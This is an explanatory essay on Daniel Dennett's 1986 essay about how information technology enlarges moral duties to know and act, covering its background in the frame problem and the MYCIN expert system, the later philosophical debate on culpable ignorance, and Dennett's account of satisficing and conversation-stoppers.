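# Daniel Dennett's "Information, Technology, and the Virtues of Ignorance" (1986)

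## What is this essay, and what prompted it?

*Information, Technology, and the Virtues of Ignorance* is an essay by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) about what people owe to others once technology gives them access to more information than they can take in. *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, published it in the summer of 1986. Dennett was known for his work on consciousness and the mind, and this was one of his few works on ethics.

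Dennett claims that information technology has made people answerable for more than their ancestors were. A person who can find out that one of her habits harms strangers, and who can change it, can no longer excuse herself by saying she could not have known. Each new source of facts, and each new way of acting at a distance, removes another such excuse. But she can attend to no more than before, so if she tries to meet all these obligations, she will run out of time long before she gets through the relevant facts. Dennett thought that the standard ethical theories offer her very little help. He wrote that people "drown in the available information, unable to make truly principled decisions".

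### Dennett in 1986

Dennett was 44 that summer. After Harvard, Oxford and six years at the University of California at Irvine, he had moved in 1971 to Tufts University, near Boston, where he directed the Center for Cognitive Studies. He had written two books on the philosophy of mind and one on free will, and edited a popular collection, *The Mind's I*, with the artificial intelligence researcher Douglas Hofstadter.

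Dennett followed that field closely. His publications list at Tufts University includes a 1984 paper on the computer as a metaphor for the mind and a 1988 article, also for *Daedalus*, on what happens when philosophers meet AI. In the 1988 article he recalled a public debate at which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, told the linguist Noam Chomsky that psychology might "turn out to be like engineering". Dennett sided with Minsky and thought that a certain kind of humanist found the idea repugnant for reasons that had little to do with science.

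The essay seems especially close to a puzzle from AI called the frame problem, which programmers met when they tried to build a robot that acts sensibly. Shalizi, in *An Attempt to Introduce the Experimental Method of Reasoning into Moral Subjects*, a 1998 review of Dennett's collected papers, explains roughly that an agent with little time has to ignore nearly everything it knows, and it can't do so by going through its knowledge item by item and setting aside what is irrelevant, because that would use up the time. Dennett had spent years on this problem as a question about minds, and in 1986 he was asking a similar question about conscience. A person with a newspaper, a telephone and a library card also has to ignore most things, and she may be to blame if she ignores the wrong ones.

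The other prompt was Dennett's dissatisfaction with moral philosophy. In *The Moral First Aid Manual*, the lectures that grew out of the essay, Dennett (1986) said he had long objected to the "wildly unrealistic idealizations" in ethics, meaning theories about what a reasoner with unlimited time and knowledge would do. As an outsider, he called his visit to the subject "licensed poaching", and he admitted that specialists had already developed most of the themes in his criticism of ethical theory, and with more precision. His ideas about information technology were much less common among philosophers at the time.

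### From lecture to book

Dennett presented his argument that computers were making good conduct harder in lectures before he published it. He spoke at Montclair State College in New Jersey in February 1986, and in March he gave a Distinguished Lecture to the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

The printed version appeared in *Art and Science*, a special issue of *Daedalus* (volume 115, number 3, 1986, pages 135 to 153), which was an unusual place for a new argument about duty in moral philosophy. Dennett continued to lecture on the subject that autumn at St. Lawrence University and the University of Kansas, and on 7 and 8 November he gave the Tanner Lectures at the University of Michigan, in which he revised and expanded the material into an account of how to make decisions under time pressure.

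MIT Press reprinted the essay in 1998 in *Brainchildren*, a collection of Dennett's papers from 1984 to 1996. According to the publisher, the papers had first appeared in "inaccessible journals". Most of them deal with minds, machines and animals, and this essay is one of only two about ethics.

### The technology he had in view

Dennett's essay appeared in 1986, three years before Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web. People learned about distant suffering from television, newspapers and mailed appeals, and went to a library if they wanted to know more. Some professionals could search commercial databases over a telephone line, for a fee. By contrast, Hartford (2019), in *How Much Should a Person Know?*, could count 25 million titles on Google Books and 160 million papers on Google Scholar, along with the local news of almost any country, all accessible from her bed. Dennett was describing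 an excess of information at a time when finding any particular fact still took some effort. If he was right about 1986, the difficulty he described can only have grown.

Dennett was also thinking about machines that would do more than store facts. The mid-1980s were boom years for AI. The US Department of Defense was paying for research, the Japanese government had started a national programme, and university researchers were founding companies. Much of the excitement was about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists to a task such as medical diagnosis.

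The best-known example was MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s. According to lecture slides from MIT, its task was to diagnose bacterial infections of the blood and choose a treatment. The slides list several reasons for choosing this field: doctors were overusing antibiotics and using them irrationally, expertise was unevenly spread, and the domain was "small" and "isolated", so a program could cover it without much information about the rest of the world.

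MYCIN had several hundred if-then rules. One of them applied to an organism that nobody had yet identified for certain. Under this rule, if the organism is gram-negative (a laboratory dye test sorts bacteria into gram-positive and gram-negative), is rod-shaped, and grows in the presence of oxygen, then there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes many found in the gut.

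The program worked backwards from what it had to establish. To identify the organism, it looked up the rules that could help and checked their conditions one at a time. It used other rules to settle a condition where it could, and otherwise prompted the doctor to type in the answer. The doctor therefore answered a long series of questions, beginning with the patient's name, sex and age, before the program gave a diagnosis and recommended a drug.

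The number 0.8 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). The doctor could qualify her answers too, on a scale of 1 to 10. Say she was sure of everything except the shape, and answered "rod" with a 7. MYCIN took the weakest of the conditions, 0.7, and multiplied it by the weight of the rule:

0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

If a second rule supported the same conclusion with a strength of 0.5, the program let it close half of the gap that remained between 0.56 and certainty:

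0.56 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.78

MYCIN's arithmetic is simple and its rules are readable. A doctor who wondered why she was being asked a question could ask to see the rule the program was working on. MYCIN has little in common with the large neural networks of later decades, whose makers do not write their rules by hand. Still, a doctor who followed its advice was acting on knowledge she might not have herself, and Dennett worried about what such reliance would do to her. In his Tanner Lectures, he also listed expert systems among the products that people sold with "inflated claims".

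Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use, so when Dennett wrote, the doctor who depends on her expert system was still mostly in the near future.

### Ideas the argument relies on

Philosophers often say that *ought implies can*, meaning that nobody is obliged to do what they are unable to do. Suppose a man has promised to drive his neighbour to the airport and his car will not start. He has no duty to drive her in a car that doesn't run, but he still has a duty to tell her, since he can do that. The principle removes only the impossible part of what someone owes. It also doesn't imply that people ought to do whatever they can, so an argument from new abilities to new duties needs a further premise about what makes the act worth doing, for instance that it would spare somebody harm.

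*Excusable ignorance* is not knowing something that a person could not reasonably have been expected to find out, so that they are not to blame for what follows. Hartford imagines a factory owner, Bob, who releases waste without checking what it does to the people who live nearby. When they fall ill, he can truthfully say that he did not know, but this does not excuse him because he should have found out. Bob had what Dennett called an obligation to know, a moral duty to find out facts that bear on how one's conduct affects others.

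Hartford's other case, about shopping, is closer to the ones that concerned Dennett. In the 1950s, farmers at Bethal, in apartheid South Africa, grew potatoes with prison labour under conditions so brutal that some prisoners died, and higher demand for potatoes gave the authorities more reason to arrest people. A shopper would have had trouble finding this out before 1959, when a widely publicised boycott brought it to general attention. Hartford says we would judge someone who bought the potatoes in ignorance in 1958 very differently from someone who did so in 1960. The harm was the same, and neither shopper intended it. The difference is how easily each could have known about it, which is what information technology changes.

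The last idea is *consequentialism*, the family of ethical theories that judge actions by their results. The most famous is utilitarianism, which tells people to bring about as much happiness as possible. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to fly to a cousin's wedding. If she believes that promises are binding, she may only need to remember whether she promised to come. A consequentialist has to ask how much pleasure her visit would give, how the flight would affect the climate, and what good the price of the ticket could do elsewhere, and it is hard to say where her list should stop. Jeremy Bentham, who founded utilitarianism in the eighteenth century, hoped to turn this kind of reckoning into a practical calculation, and he put its headings into verse so that people could memorise them. Applying such a theory takes a lot of information. This did little harm while facts were scarce, because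 people could foresee only a few effects and could think about them all, but Dennett thought that abundant information exposes it as a weakness.

### What the title means

The title refers to a virtue of earlier generations and isn't advice to switch off the news. Dennett wrote that these generations were "epistemically impoverished" because they had few means of finding out about effects and problems beyond their own surroundings. Even well into the nineteenth century, most people knew too little and had too little power to have definite obligations to anyone outside their local communities. A villager who dealt fairly with her neighbours and looked after her family had done about all that anyone could ask of her. She could plan her life with a clear conscience, partly because there was so much she had no way of learning. Dennett called this "a virtue that depended on unavoidable ignorance".

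"Virtue" is a slightly odd word for the villager's ignorance, because it usually names a trait such as courage or honesty, and her ignorance was not an achievement. She had something closer to innocence, a good record that she could keep without superhuman effort. It seems fair to Dennett to read the word in this weaker sense, since his argument depends only on the good record.

Dennett wrote that modern technology had "robbed us" of the virtues of unavoidable ignorance, and he did not suggest that anyone could recover them by avoiding information. Someone who refuses to look has chosen her ignorance, and chosen ignorance excuses much less than the unavoidable kind.

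### Reception

The strongest recorded reaction to the essay came from Cosma Shalizi, a statistician trained in physics. On the *Daniel Dennett* page of his online notebook, which he last revised substantially in 2004, he called it "one of the most disturbing things I've ever read about the consequences of computerization". He had already called both of the ethics papers in *Brainchildren* "disturbing" in his 1998 review of the book. He didn't explain in either place what disturbed him.

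Moral philosophers were slow to take up the problem of how much information is available. Hartford dates the current debate about blame for ignorance, at least in some respects, to Gideon Rosen's work in the early 2000s, but much of that debate concerns people who lack a particular fact or hold a mistaken moral belief. *The Obligation to Know* (Vanderheiden 2016), published thirty years after Dennett's essay, addresses the quantity of information in relation to climate change and the duties of citizens. It argues for a limited obligation to find out about one's part in harmful social practices. Hartford wrote in 2019 that philosophers had paid the problem relatively little attention, and in a footnote she listed two other treatments of it, Vanderheiden's article and Dennett's essay.

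## Why would knowing more make us owe more?

Dennett begins with a fact about technology and ends with a claim about duty. Laid out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody is to blame for neglecting a harm or a need that she had no way of finding out about.
2. Information technology has made much of this ignorance avoidable.
3. Other technologies have given ordinary people the power to affect strangers far away.
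4. Someone who can find out that she is harming people, or that she could help them, ought to find out and act, unless something more important stands in the way.
5. So as technology improves, people acquire more duties to know and more duties to help.
6. They have no more time and attention than before.
7. So they can't carry out all these duties, and they have no principled way of choosing among them.

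The villager had a clear conscience because she had only what Dennett calls a "limited, manageable stock of local knowledge" (p. 144) and because she lacked power. Even if she had somehow heard of a famine on another continent, she could have done nothing about it. Vanderheiden quotes the main passages.

A driver has always had to check whether someone is standing behind her car before she backs up. Now she also has to wonder how her driving, and her buying a car at all, affects air pollution, acid rain, and the local and global economy (p. 145). She can fulfill the old duty with a glance over her shoulder, but no quick check fulfills the new one. Her exhaust mixes with everyone else's, the damage turns up somewhere she will never go, and she could read about it for years.

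She learns some of these facts without effort. On the same page, in a phrase Hartford picks up, Dennett describes "a small, shifting core" of "temporarily famous" common knowledge, the things everybody happens to have heard about at the moment. They are a tiny part of what she could find out.

In his best-known contrast (p. 149), Dennett compares a walker who hears one drowning man cry for help with people today, who hear "a thousand cries for help" every day, "complete with volumes of information on how we might oblige". Most ethical theories easily handle the first case, but Dennett objects that almost nobody faces a problem of that form any more. The rule that you should save a life whenever you can do so with little sacrifice works well for one drowning man. With a thousand, it gives the same answer each time, so it doesn't help someone who has to decide whom to leave in the water. Dennett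 thought the traditional systems offered only silence or "transparent handwaving" on this problem.

More facts would not necessarily help her choose. In a note to his Tanner Lectures, Dennett cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill on two utilitarians, Peter Singer and Garrett Hardin, who had the same information about famine. Singer concluded that we should take drastic steps to feed the victims, and Hardin that we should take drastic steps to prevent short-sighted efforts to feed them. Their disagreement suggests that no principled choice exists but doesn't prove it, since one of them may have been wrong.

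Another difference is that the driver is doing harm, while the walker has merely come across a drowning man. Vanderheiden points out that a person could try to withdraw from the global economy and live without adding carbon to the atmosphere, and so contribute less to distant harms. She could still help people in distress, and refusing to hear about them would not cancel her duty to help.

### Does overload excuse us?

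An obvious objection is that, if ought implies can, nobody can have a duty to answer a thousand cries for help a day. We would then be excused because we have too many facts to act on, much as our ancestors were excused because they couldn't get the facts, and our consciences could be about as clear as theirs.

Hartford agrees that nobody has to keep up with everything that bears on their conduct, since a lifetime is too short for it. But she argues that this excuses people only from what they can't do, and hardly anyone is near that limit. "We could easily do more, and with effort a great deal more", she writes. A woman with a free hour in the evening can't excuse not opening one report by pointing to the million she will never reach. Reading even one is a gain if it keeps her from unknowingly doing wrong.

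The objection has a further difficulty. She could answer any one of the thousand cries, but not all of them, so the principle removes her duty to answer them all but doesn't establish which ones she may ignore.

Hartford therefore distinguishes what is impossible from what is too demanding. Someone may be able to fulfil a duty even though it takes every hour she would otherwise spend on her friends, her work or her garden. This suggests a small correction to Dennett. If ought implies can, people don't have more duties than they can meet. But they may well have a duty to keep going until they reach their limit, which would still be too demanding.

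### A limited duty to know

Vanderheiden tries to say where the duty stops. He argues that the usual account of excusable ignorance assumes that information is scarce. On that account, a person must keep looking until finding out more would take more effort than due care requires. When almost any single fact takes little effort to find, she never reaches that point, although the facts taken together are far more than she can absorb. Vanderheiden concludes that people can be excused for their ignorance when there is too much information as well as when there is too little.

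Dennett replaces the rule with the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's principle that the more harm your ignorance could do, the harder you must try to remedy it. The duty also varies with a person's position. We can expect everyone to know that racist remarks help to keep people down, but only those who serve food need to know the dietary rules of local religious minorities, because only they could unknowingly break them.

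A shopper can't easily apply this rule to a danger she has never heard of. Vanderheiden imagines buying a garment made by slaves. He thinks slavery is evil and tries to shop conscientiously, but neither the news he follows nor the human rights groups he subscribes to have mentioned slavery in the clothing trade. To find out, he would have to look up reports on labour camps, trace where his garment came from and connect the two, but he has no reason to do this.

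The philosopher Michael Zimmerman would consider him blameless. Zimmerman holds that people are culpable for acting in ignorance only if they are culpable for the ignorance itself, which requires that they saw it might lead to harm and did nothing about it. Vanderheiden finds this too lenient, because someone who took no notice of climate science would know too little to be blamed. He wants people to make reasonable efforts to look for relevant facts before they know the facts are relevant. He admits that this revives Dennett's worry about how far the duty extends.

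Part of Vanderheiden's answer is that much of the burden belongs to governments. They pay for research, employ scientists and can ask national academies for advice, so they have far less excuse than ordinary people for not knowing something, and they can do far more about what they learn. Writers on climate ethics often say that ignorance stopped being an excuse in 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, published its first assessment. Vanderheiden thinks this is right for the governments that commissioned the report. He thinks applying the same date to ordinary people is a kind of category mistake, and mentions that he didn't read an IPCC report himself until years later.

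Companies have a heavier duty too. Vanderheiden draws on Talbot Page, who argued in 1986 that a chemical firm should pay for the harm its products do, even if it could not have known about that harm. This gives the firm a reason to test its chemicals, which it would have reason to avoid if ignorance were a defence. Its obligation to know therefore covers facts that nobody has discovered yet.

Vanderheiden argues that individuals, and not only the state, have to know about harmful practices, because otherwise citizens would be in a poor position to criticise the state. He asks them to learn about their own role in such practices, to inform others, and to challenge the social norms that make the harm look normal. He is also wary of excusing people too readily, since an excuse can imply that a harmful custom is acceptable.

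This division of labour seems sensible, but it doesn't specify how much a citizen has to do. According to an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020), a duty to question all one's beliefs seems like poor advice, and a duty to reflect "to some reasonable degree" is too vague to be useful. Vanderheiden's "reasonable efforts" can also be criticised as too vague.

### Samuel's vegetables

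Hartford doubts that anyone can draw the line in the right place. Her main example, borrowed from the philosopher Gwen Bradford, is Samuel, who buys vegetables without realising that slaves picked them. The owners watch sales closely and will treat the slaves more harshly if sales go up, so each purchase makes things worse. Suppose he could have learned this from five minutes of reading. Most people would say he should have known, because five minutes is very little to ask when the harm is so serious.

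But the same reasoning applies to everything else he could easily look up, such as the effects of the other things he buys, what his country does abroad, or whether a joke he likes is insulting to someone. If, to use invented numbers, 20,000 such questions bear on his life in a year and each takes five minutes, he needs about 1,670 hours to look them all up, which is roughly a full-time job. If he owes only an hour a week, he will look up 624, or about 3 per cent. He will then very probably never ask about the vegetables, so he has an excuse for a wrong that five minutes would have prevented.

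Hartford's dilemma is that a duty strict enough to give the right verdict on Samuel is crushing once he applies it to his whole life, while a duty he could live with would be too lenient.

Rescher's rule about effort and stakes does not remove the difficulty for him. Hartford discusses a similar proposal by Alexander Guerrero and replies that people often don't know what the stakes are. Samuel is in what she, following Guerrero, calls deep ignorance. He doesn't know, and he doesn't know that there is anything to know. She thinks he can still be to blame, because we owe it to others to find out when our conduct raises a moral question.

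### The ways out that Hartford rejects

Perhaps the duty to know is real but gives way to more important things. A doctor should read the medical journals, but she can let them pile up during an epidemic. It is hard, though, to decide what counts as more important. If only a weightier moral duty does, then hardly anything in an ordinary day qualifies, and Samuel must still give up his evenings. Bradford is more generous and counts "the good of living as the author of one's life" among the things that can outweigh the duty. Hartford answers that this is plausible for small wrongs, but that it would be absurd to excuse Bob, the factory owner, because he was busy being the author of his life. Bradford's solution is to let the stakes decide, but Samuel can't tell what the stakes are.

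Another suggestion is that people need only keep up with common knowledge, Dennett's "temporarily famous" facts. On this view, nobody has an excuse for using a plastic straw after a widely publicised boycott, but we might forgive someone who doesn't know how producing almond milk harms the environment. Hartford thinks this describes fairly well how people behave, but she calls it "morally bankrupt" as a standard because it confuses what people are paying attention to with what deserves their attention. News coverage favours scandals and celebrity meltdowns over suffering that goes on year after year, because that suffering isn't new.

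The state could perhaps carry the burden, as in a stronger version of Vanderheiden's proposal, if it pursued moral ends for their own sake. Citizens would then only have to make sure that it kept doing so. Hartford finds this utopian. Many states do harm in their citizens' names, which gives those citizens more to find out about.

The most promising idea is to judge a person's moral knowledge as a whole. People can't give to every good cause, and we don't blame them for leaving some out if they give enough overall. Similarly, Samuel might have done his duty once he knew enough about moral matters in general. Hartford asks us to imagine that Samuel is an expert on the endangered leopard toad and on the plastic particles in our surroundings. This does not seem to excuse him for buying the vegetables. If we reply that he should have studied something more important, he has to compare everything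 he might learn about before he can choose, so the burden returns. The standard would also be very hard to apply to other people, because we would have to examine all of a person's moral knowledge before we could blame him for a single gap in it.

Hartford notes that the comparison with charity is misleading, because people usually regard giving as optional but not avoiding wrongdoing. Her objection is therefore convincing for harms people cause, but less so for needs they might relieve. A woman who answers a fair number of the thousand cries for help may have done enough, even though she could have answered others. But a driver can't make up for the harm her car does by being well informed about something else. If this is right, Dennett's driver presents a harder problem than his drowning man, although he emphasized the drowning man more.

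Hartford ends without a solution. She accepts that some ignorance must be excusable when there is so much to know, but says that we no longer have a way to tell which. It is fairly clear what a person could not have known when facts are scarce, but when thousands of facts are within reach, nobody can say which ones they ought to have looked up.

### Replies since 2019

Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, disputes the assumption that the facts are easy to get. Many are mixed up with falsehoods, and a layperson often can't tell a good source from a bad one. A parent who hears that a vaccine causes autism can ask a paediatrician. Someone who wants to know whether exploited workers made her phone will find accusations and the company's promises, but no obvious expert to consult. Whether someone is to blame for not knowing also depends on what the people around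 them know. If news of the potato boycott had not spread beyond the region, Pongiglione argues, we could blame a shopper in Bethal in 1960 for his ignorance, but not one in Cape Town.

Pongiglione also thinks it is far too demanding to expect laypeople to search for tragedies that nobody is talking about. Investigative journalists, experts and institutions are better at this, and the public is more likely to believe them. This makes Samuel's list much shorter. However, she says that ignorance is always culpable when reliable facts are easy to find and widely known. There may be a great many such facts, and if so, a smaller version of the dilemma remains.

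Berg (2023) takes a different approach in *Is There a Duty to Read the News?*, arguing that we should read the news out of respect for strangers, even when our actions don't affect them directly. Berg calls this an imperfect duty, meaning that people have some freedom over when and how to fulfil it. That freedom makes the duty easier to live with than the one Hartford fears, but it would also allow Samuel to skip the article about his vegetables. An imperfect duty therefore seems better suited to the cries for help than to harms he causes.

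The narrowest and most recent proposal is in Licon's *You Oughta Know* (2025), which is about people who avoid a fact because they suspect it would make them change their ways. In Licon's example, Winston likes meat but has a feeling that eating it is wrong. He throws away leaflets about it and hides from a vegan friend at mealtimes, because he expects the arguments would persuade him to stop. Licon argues that Winston has a duty to learn what he is avoiding, provided he can get the knowledge and is aware that it would be enough to move him to act better.

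Winston can't excuse himself by appealing to the principle that ought implies can, because he couldn't avoid the facts so skilfully unless he were able to find them. His duty is also manageable, since it covers only what he is already taking trouble not to learn.

The drawback is that the duty applies to few people. Taken literally, Licon's second condition exempts a shopper who knows that no fact about slavery would change what she buys, though she seems worse than Winston. It also exempts Samuel, who has never wondered where his vegetables come from.

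## How can anyone decide well when there is too much to consider?

Vanderheiden and Hartford both look for the point where the duty to know stops. In *The Moral First Aid Manual*, Dennett asks how people should decide if nobody ever finds it. He returns to the thousand cries for help only near the end, after explaining how people with too little time could still choose reasonably well.

Dennett says that philosophers leave ordinary decisions to a lesser subject, which he jokingly calls "What to Do Until the Doctor of Philosophy Arrives". He proposes to write this first aid manual on the assumption that the doctor is never coming.

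### Mill's almanac

Nineteenth-century critics of utilitarianism complained that nobody has time to calculate the effects of an action before doing it. John Stuart Mill replied in 1861 that sailors don't calculate the *Nautical Almanac* at sea either. The almanac is a yearly book of tables that lets a navigator quickly find the positions of the sun, moon, planets and major stars at any second of the coming year. Astronomers do the sums in advance, and Mill thought people similarly go through life with their minds already made up on the common questions of right and wrong.

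Dennett thinks weather forecasting is a better comparison. Forecasters at the time divided the atmosphere over North America into about 100,000 cells, each some thirty miles across and ten thousand feet high, and calculating how conditions in each would change strained the largest computers. Dennett imagines a weather bureau with a perfect method that needs a month of computing to predict tomorrow's weather. A visitor admires the machines and asks how the staff use them for the daily forecast, but the staff make that forecast without them. They look over the maps, consult their favourite sayings about red skies and aching joints, and take a vote, and they are right fairly often.

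Moral philosophers are worse off than these forecasters, who at least agree on their theory. No one has derived everyday rules such as "keep your promises" from an ethical theory the way astronomers derive the almanac from astronomy. Dennett's closest candidate for such a derivation is the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on Tit for Tat, the rule of cooperating at first and then treating others as they last treated you. The rule's proven advantages depend on the parties caring enough about their future dealings, and people can argue endlessly about whether the parties do.

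Mill could answer that a rule may be reliable even if nobody has derived it, since people have had thousands of years to learn what lying and stealing lead to. The forecasters' sayings also work fairly well, but the forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, and Dennett doubts that anyone gets such a clear result in ethics.

### The Three Mile Island Effect

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Dennett asks whether this was good or bad. Anyone whose plans risk such an accident needs to know how much weight to give it, but he thinks nobody can say.

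Dennett returned to the question in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), in a chapter on ethics that reuses much of the lecture. He points out that more precise measurement would not help, because we don't even know whether the accident's value is positive or negative. The accident may have warned people away from something much worse, such as another Chernobyl.

Chess programs face a similar difficulty because they can't follow every line of play to the end. Instead, a program looks a few moves ahead and scores the resulting position. If it stops in the middle of an exchange, it may score the capture of a queen as a gain when the opponent is about to win the game. Programmers therefore make it look a little further, until the captures stop. Dennett says that life has no such quiet point that we can rely on, and no final result like checkmate to settle how good our earlier choices were.

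Philosophers now call this problem cluelessness. James Lenman argued in an influential paper that we know too little about the distant effects of our actions for consequentialism to guide us. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, replies on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better results, even if we can't trace the effects of a single act. By this reasoning, careless reactor maintenance would be a bad policy even if one meltdown happened to do some good.

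Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) argues that unforeseeable effects often don't matter to a decision. If they are as likely to be good as bad, they add nothing to the expected value of either option. She accepts that a harder problem remains when we have specific reasons to expect effects in opposite directions. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between the two cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

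Three Mile Island seems to be one of Greaves's harder cases, because the accident may have made reactors safer but may also have led power companies to burn more coal. Dennett's example therefore stands up to these replies better than his general claim that we can't calculate the effects of our actions unless we set arbitrary limits on them.

Dennett doesn't think Immanuel Kant's followers do any better. Kant told people to act only on a maxim, or personal rule, that they could want everyone to follow. But the woman deciding whether to fly to her cousin's wedding could be acting on "I visit my family", "I keep my promises" or "I fly whenever the train is slow", and she has to choose which to test. Dennett says the supply of maxims seems inexhaustible. He is also unimpressed by the advice to become a virtuous person who will simply know what to do, because it doesn't explain how the virtuous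 person decides.

### The fellowship

Dennett then sets his audience a problem about a philosophy department that has agreed to award a twelve-year fellowship to the most promising graduate student of philosophy in the country. By the deadline it has 250,000 valid applications, each with a long dossier, samples of written work and testimonials. Every applicant has a right to equal consideration, and it is too late to tighten the rules. Hiring enough people to read everything would use up the money for the award. In the 1995 version, Dennett adds that he wants no "fantasies about technological fixes".

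His colleagues tended to settle on much the same answer. They would first narrow the field by something easy to check, such as average grades, the number of philosophy courses taken or even the weight of the dossier. Then they would pick 50 or 100 finalists at random, read those dossiers carefully and vote.

Dennett thinks five features of this solution are present in all decisions made under time pressure. One is that there is too much to consider, even though all of it is available. He gives no times, but at half an hour each the dossiers would take 125,000 hours, or about 62 years for one person working full time. A department of twenty could finish in about three years if its members did no teaching.

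The department also uses crude rules to eliminate candidates. Nobody thinks grades are a dependable sign of promise, but they are quick to check and certainly a better guide than the number of letters in a surname. Dennett says the department should go straight to the lottery if no quick rule has any merit.

The lottery is the third feature. The department gives up control over part of the task but remains responsible for the result, which Dennett calls "the scary part". Some simple arithmetic makes it less scary. Suppose the department draws 100 finalists at random without any first cut. The chance that they include the single best applicant is only 1 in 2,500. But the chance that they include at least one from the top 1 per cent is

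1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or about 63 per cent. For the top 5 per cent, the same calculation gives more than 99 per cent. The committee can read 100 dossiers in 50 hours, so it can have a good chance of finding an excellent candidate for a tiny fraction of the work.

The same arithmetic supports what Dennett says about cuts. Suppose a minimum grade removes half the field but only a fifth of the top 1 per cent. The chance of drawing at least one of these top candidates then rises from 63 to about 80 per cent. If the minimum grade removed 70 per cent of the top candidates instead, the chance would fall to about 45 per cent, and the department would have done better without a minimum grade.

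The committee then checks the result by reading the finalists' work, to try to make up for the crudeness of the earlier steps. It can reject a poor finalist, but it can't bring back a brilliant applicant who missed the cut. The last feature is second-guessing. Some of the losers could probably convince a jury that they were better than the winner, so the department might lose if they sued. Dennett thinks its members could still rightly feel that they could not have decided better at the time.

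This defence is stronger for the lottery than for the cuts. A lottery gives every applicant the same chance, but a minimum grade works against students from colleges that mark severely, and they may never learn why they lost. If every committee in the country uses the same quick rule, the same people lose each time. Dennett admits that the rules are second-rate, but he doesn't discuss who is harmed by their mistakes.

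### When is good enough good enough?

Dennett calls the whole procedure an example of *satisficing*. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, used this word for taking an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. A strict satisficer would read the dossiers in random order and give the fellowship to the first applicant who met a fixed standard. If the standard were being in the top 1 per cent, and the readers could recognise such applicants, they would read 100 dossiers on average. Dennett uses the word more loosely, for any process that cuts the search short and accepts the result.

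Dennett finds the same pattern at every level. When the department meets to discuss the problem, its members have more suggestions than they can discuss in two hours, so the chairman ignores some, lets members argue about the rest for a while, picks out a few points and calls a vote. A member who didn't get to speak decides whether to protest in a similar way, in her own head. He extends the idea to natural selection, which also works with whatever is available.

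The danger is that, if all real decisions are like this, people may conclude that their own are as good as they could be. Dennett calls this the *Panglossian slide*, after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that we live in the best of all possible worlds. Dennett notes that a pessimist could agree with Dr Pangloss and add that unfortunately no better world is possible. In the same way, a department can begin with the modest claim that it did the best it could and end up boasting that it has found the best possible method.

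Dennett replies that such claims always depend on what we treat as fixed. The chairman who says there was no time to hear everyone has assumed that the meeting must end after two hours. We can always ask whether a supposed limit could be moved and whether we would want to move it. He thinks there is no neutral position from which to settle these questions once and for all.

This explains how the slide happens, but does little to stop a lazy person from exploiting it. Hartford's woman with a free hour in the evening could say that she has reached her limit when she would just prefer to watch television. Dennett gives her no way to tell a limit from a preference, so the defence that she did her best is only as good as her account of what she could do.

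### Conversation-stoppers

A department that wants to decide well needs members who quickly raise the right points. Dennett would make them specialists, each a little narrow-minded, because having several colleagues who all think of the same thing is no use. But these specialists will never stop talking, so they also need *conversation-stoppers*, considerations that end deliberation in a way reasonable people will accept. His examples include "But that would be murder" and "But that would be to break a promise".

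Suppose someone proposes giving the fellowship to a rich donor's nephew, because the donor would then pay for three more. The department could spend an afternoon working out how much good three fellowships would do. But if a colleague objects that the department promised an open competition, most members will probably let the matter drop.

A stopper has to appeal to their reason, because intelligent people will ask why they should fall silent at a magic word, though a computer program might simply do so. But it also has to discourage them from reasoning further. If they first had to prove that people should keep promises, they would then have to defend the premises of the proof, and they would never get back to the fellowship. Dennett expects only temporary compromises, in which a rule survives scrutiny long enough to be useful, and he doesn't want to put any rule permanently beyond question.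 Bentham called natural rights "nonsense upon stilts", and Dennett answers that they may be good nonsense because the stilts keep them above most of the argument.

Too much reflection can also be harmful in itself. Dennett borrows an example from Hofstadter in which twenty former classmates sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. Clearly nobody should push, but then they may start to wonder whether someone else is having doubts. Holding back still has the higher expected payoff unless each of the others is more than about 11 per cent likely to push. A small doubt is therefore harmless unless it grows, but clever people may make it grow by thinking about each other's doubts. Dennett concludes that a little dogmatism can be useful.

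Dennett thinks that if rules work partly because people don't examine them, the best manual may have to rely on persuasion as well as argument, and different readers may need different versions. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that a society's ethical institutions should not depend on its members misunderstanding how they work. Dennett dislikes the idea of an elite inventing useful myths for everyone else, but he says we would be very lucky to find a completely open way to improve ourselves.

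Dennett thinks most people cope with the many cries for help by relying on habits that keep their attention on their own projects. He calls these habits "indefensible" because nobody could justify them by considering everything, but he puts the word in quotation marks because nobody could live without them. Now and then a conversation-stopper interrupts these habits, and people who want our attention compete for it much as advertisers do.

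This plausibly explains how people get through the day, but it is less helpful to Samuel in the vegetable shop. The objection "But that would support slavery" would stop him at once, but his habits keep it from coming up. He needs a colleague or an alert habit of mind to raise it, and Dennett doesn't explain how to acquire one that would pick out this objection from thousands of others. He said that writing the manual properly would take experiments by psychologists and formal analysis, and that he wasn't ready to do the work himself.

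### Cognitive limits as a virtue

Dennett presented the argument in 1995 as a consequence of evolution. Human beings are products of a short-sighted process and have to search for moral answers in a short-sighted way, so he saw little hope of finding a formula for doing right. He didn't think this was a reason for despair, since people can keep redesigning their habits.

Rancourt (2024), in *The Virtue of Ignorance*, goes further and argues that nobody could reason at all without cognitive limits. He writes about belief, not moral choice, and doesn't cite Dennett. He starts from the fact that our evidence almost never rules out every way of being wrong. If we had to answer every possible doubt before believing something, we would believe almost nothing. We can form beliefs because most doubts never occur to us, and we dismiss many of the others without argument.

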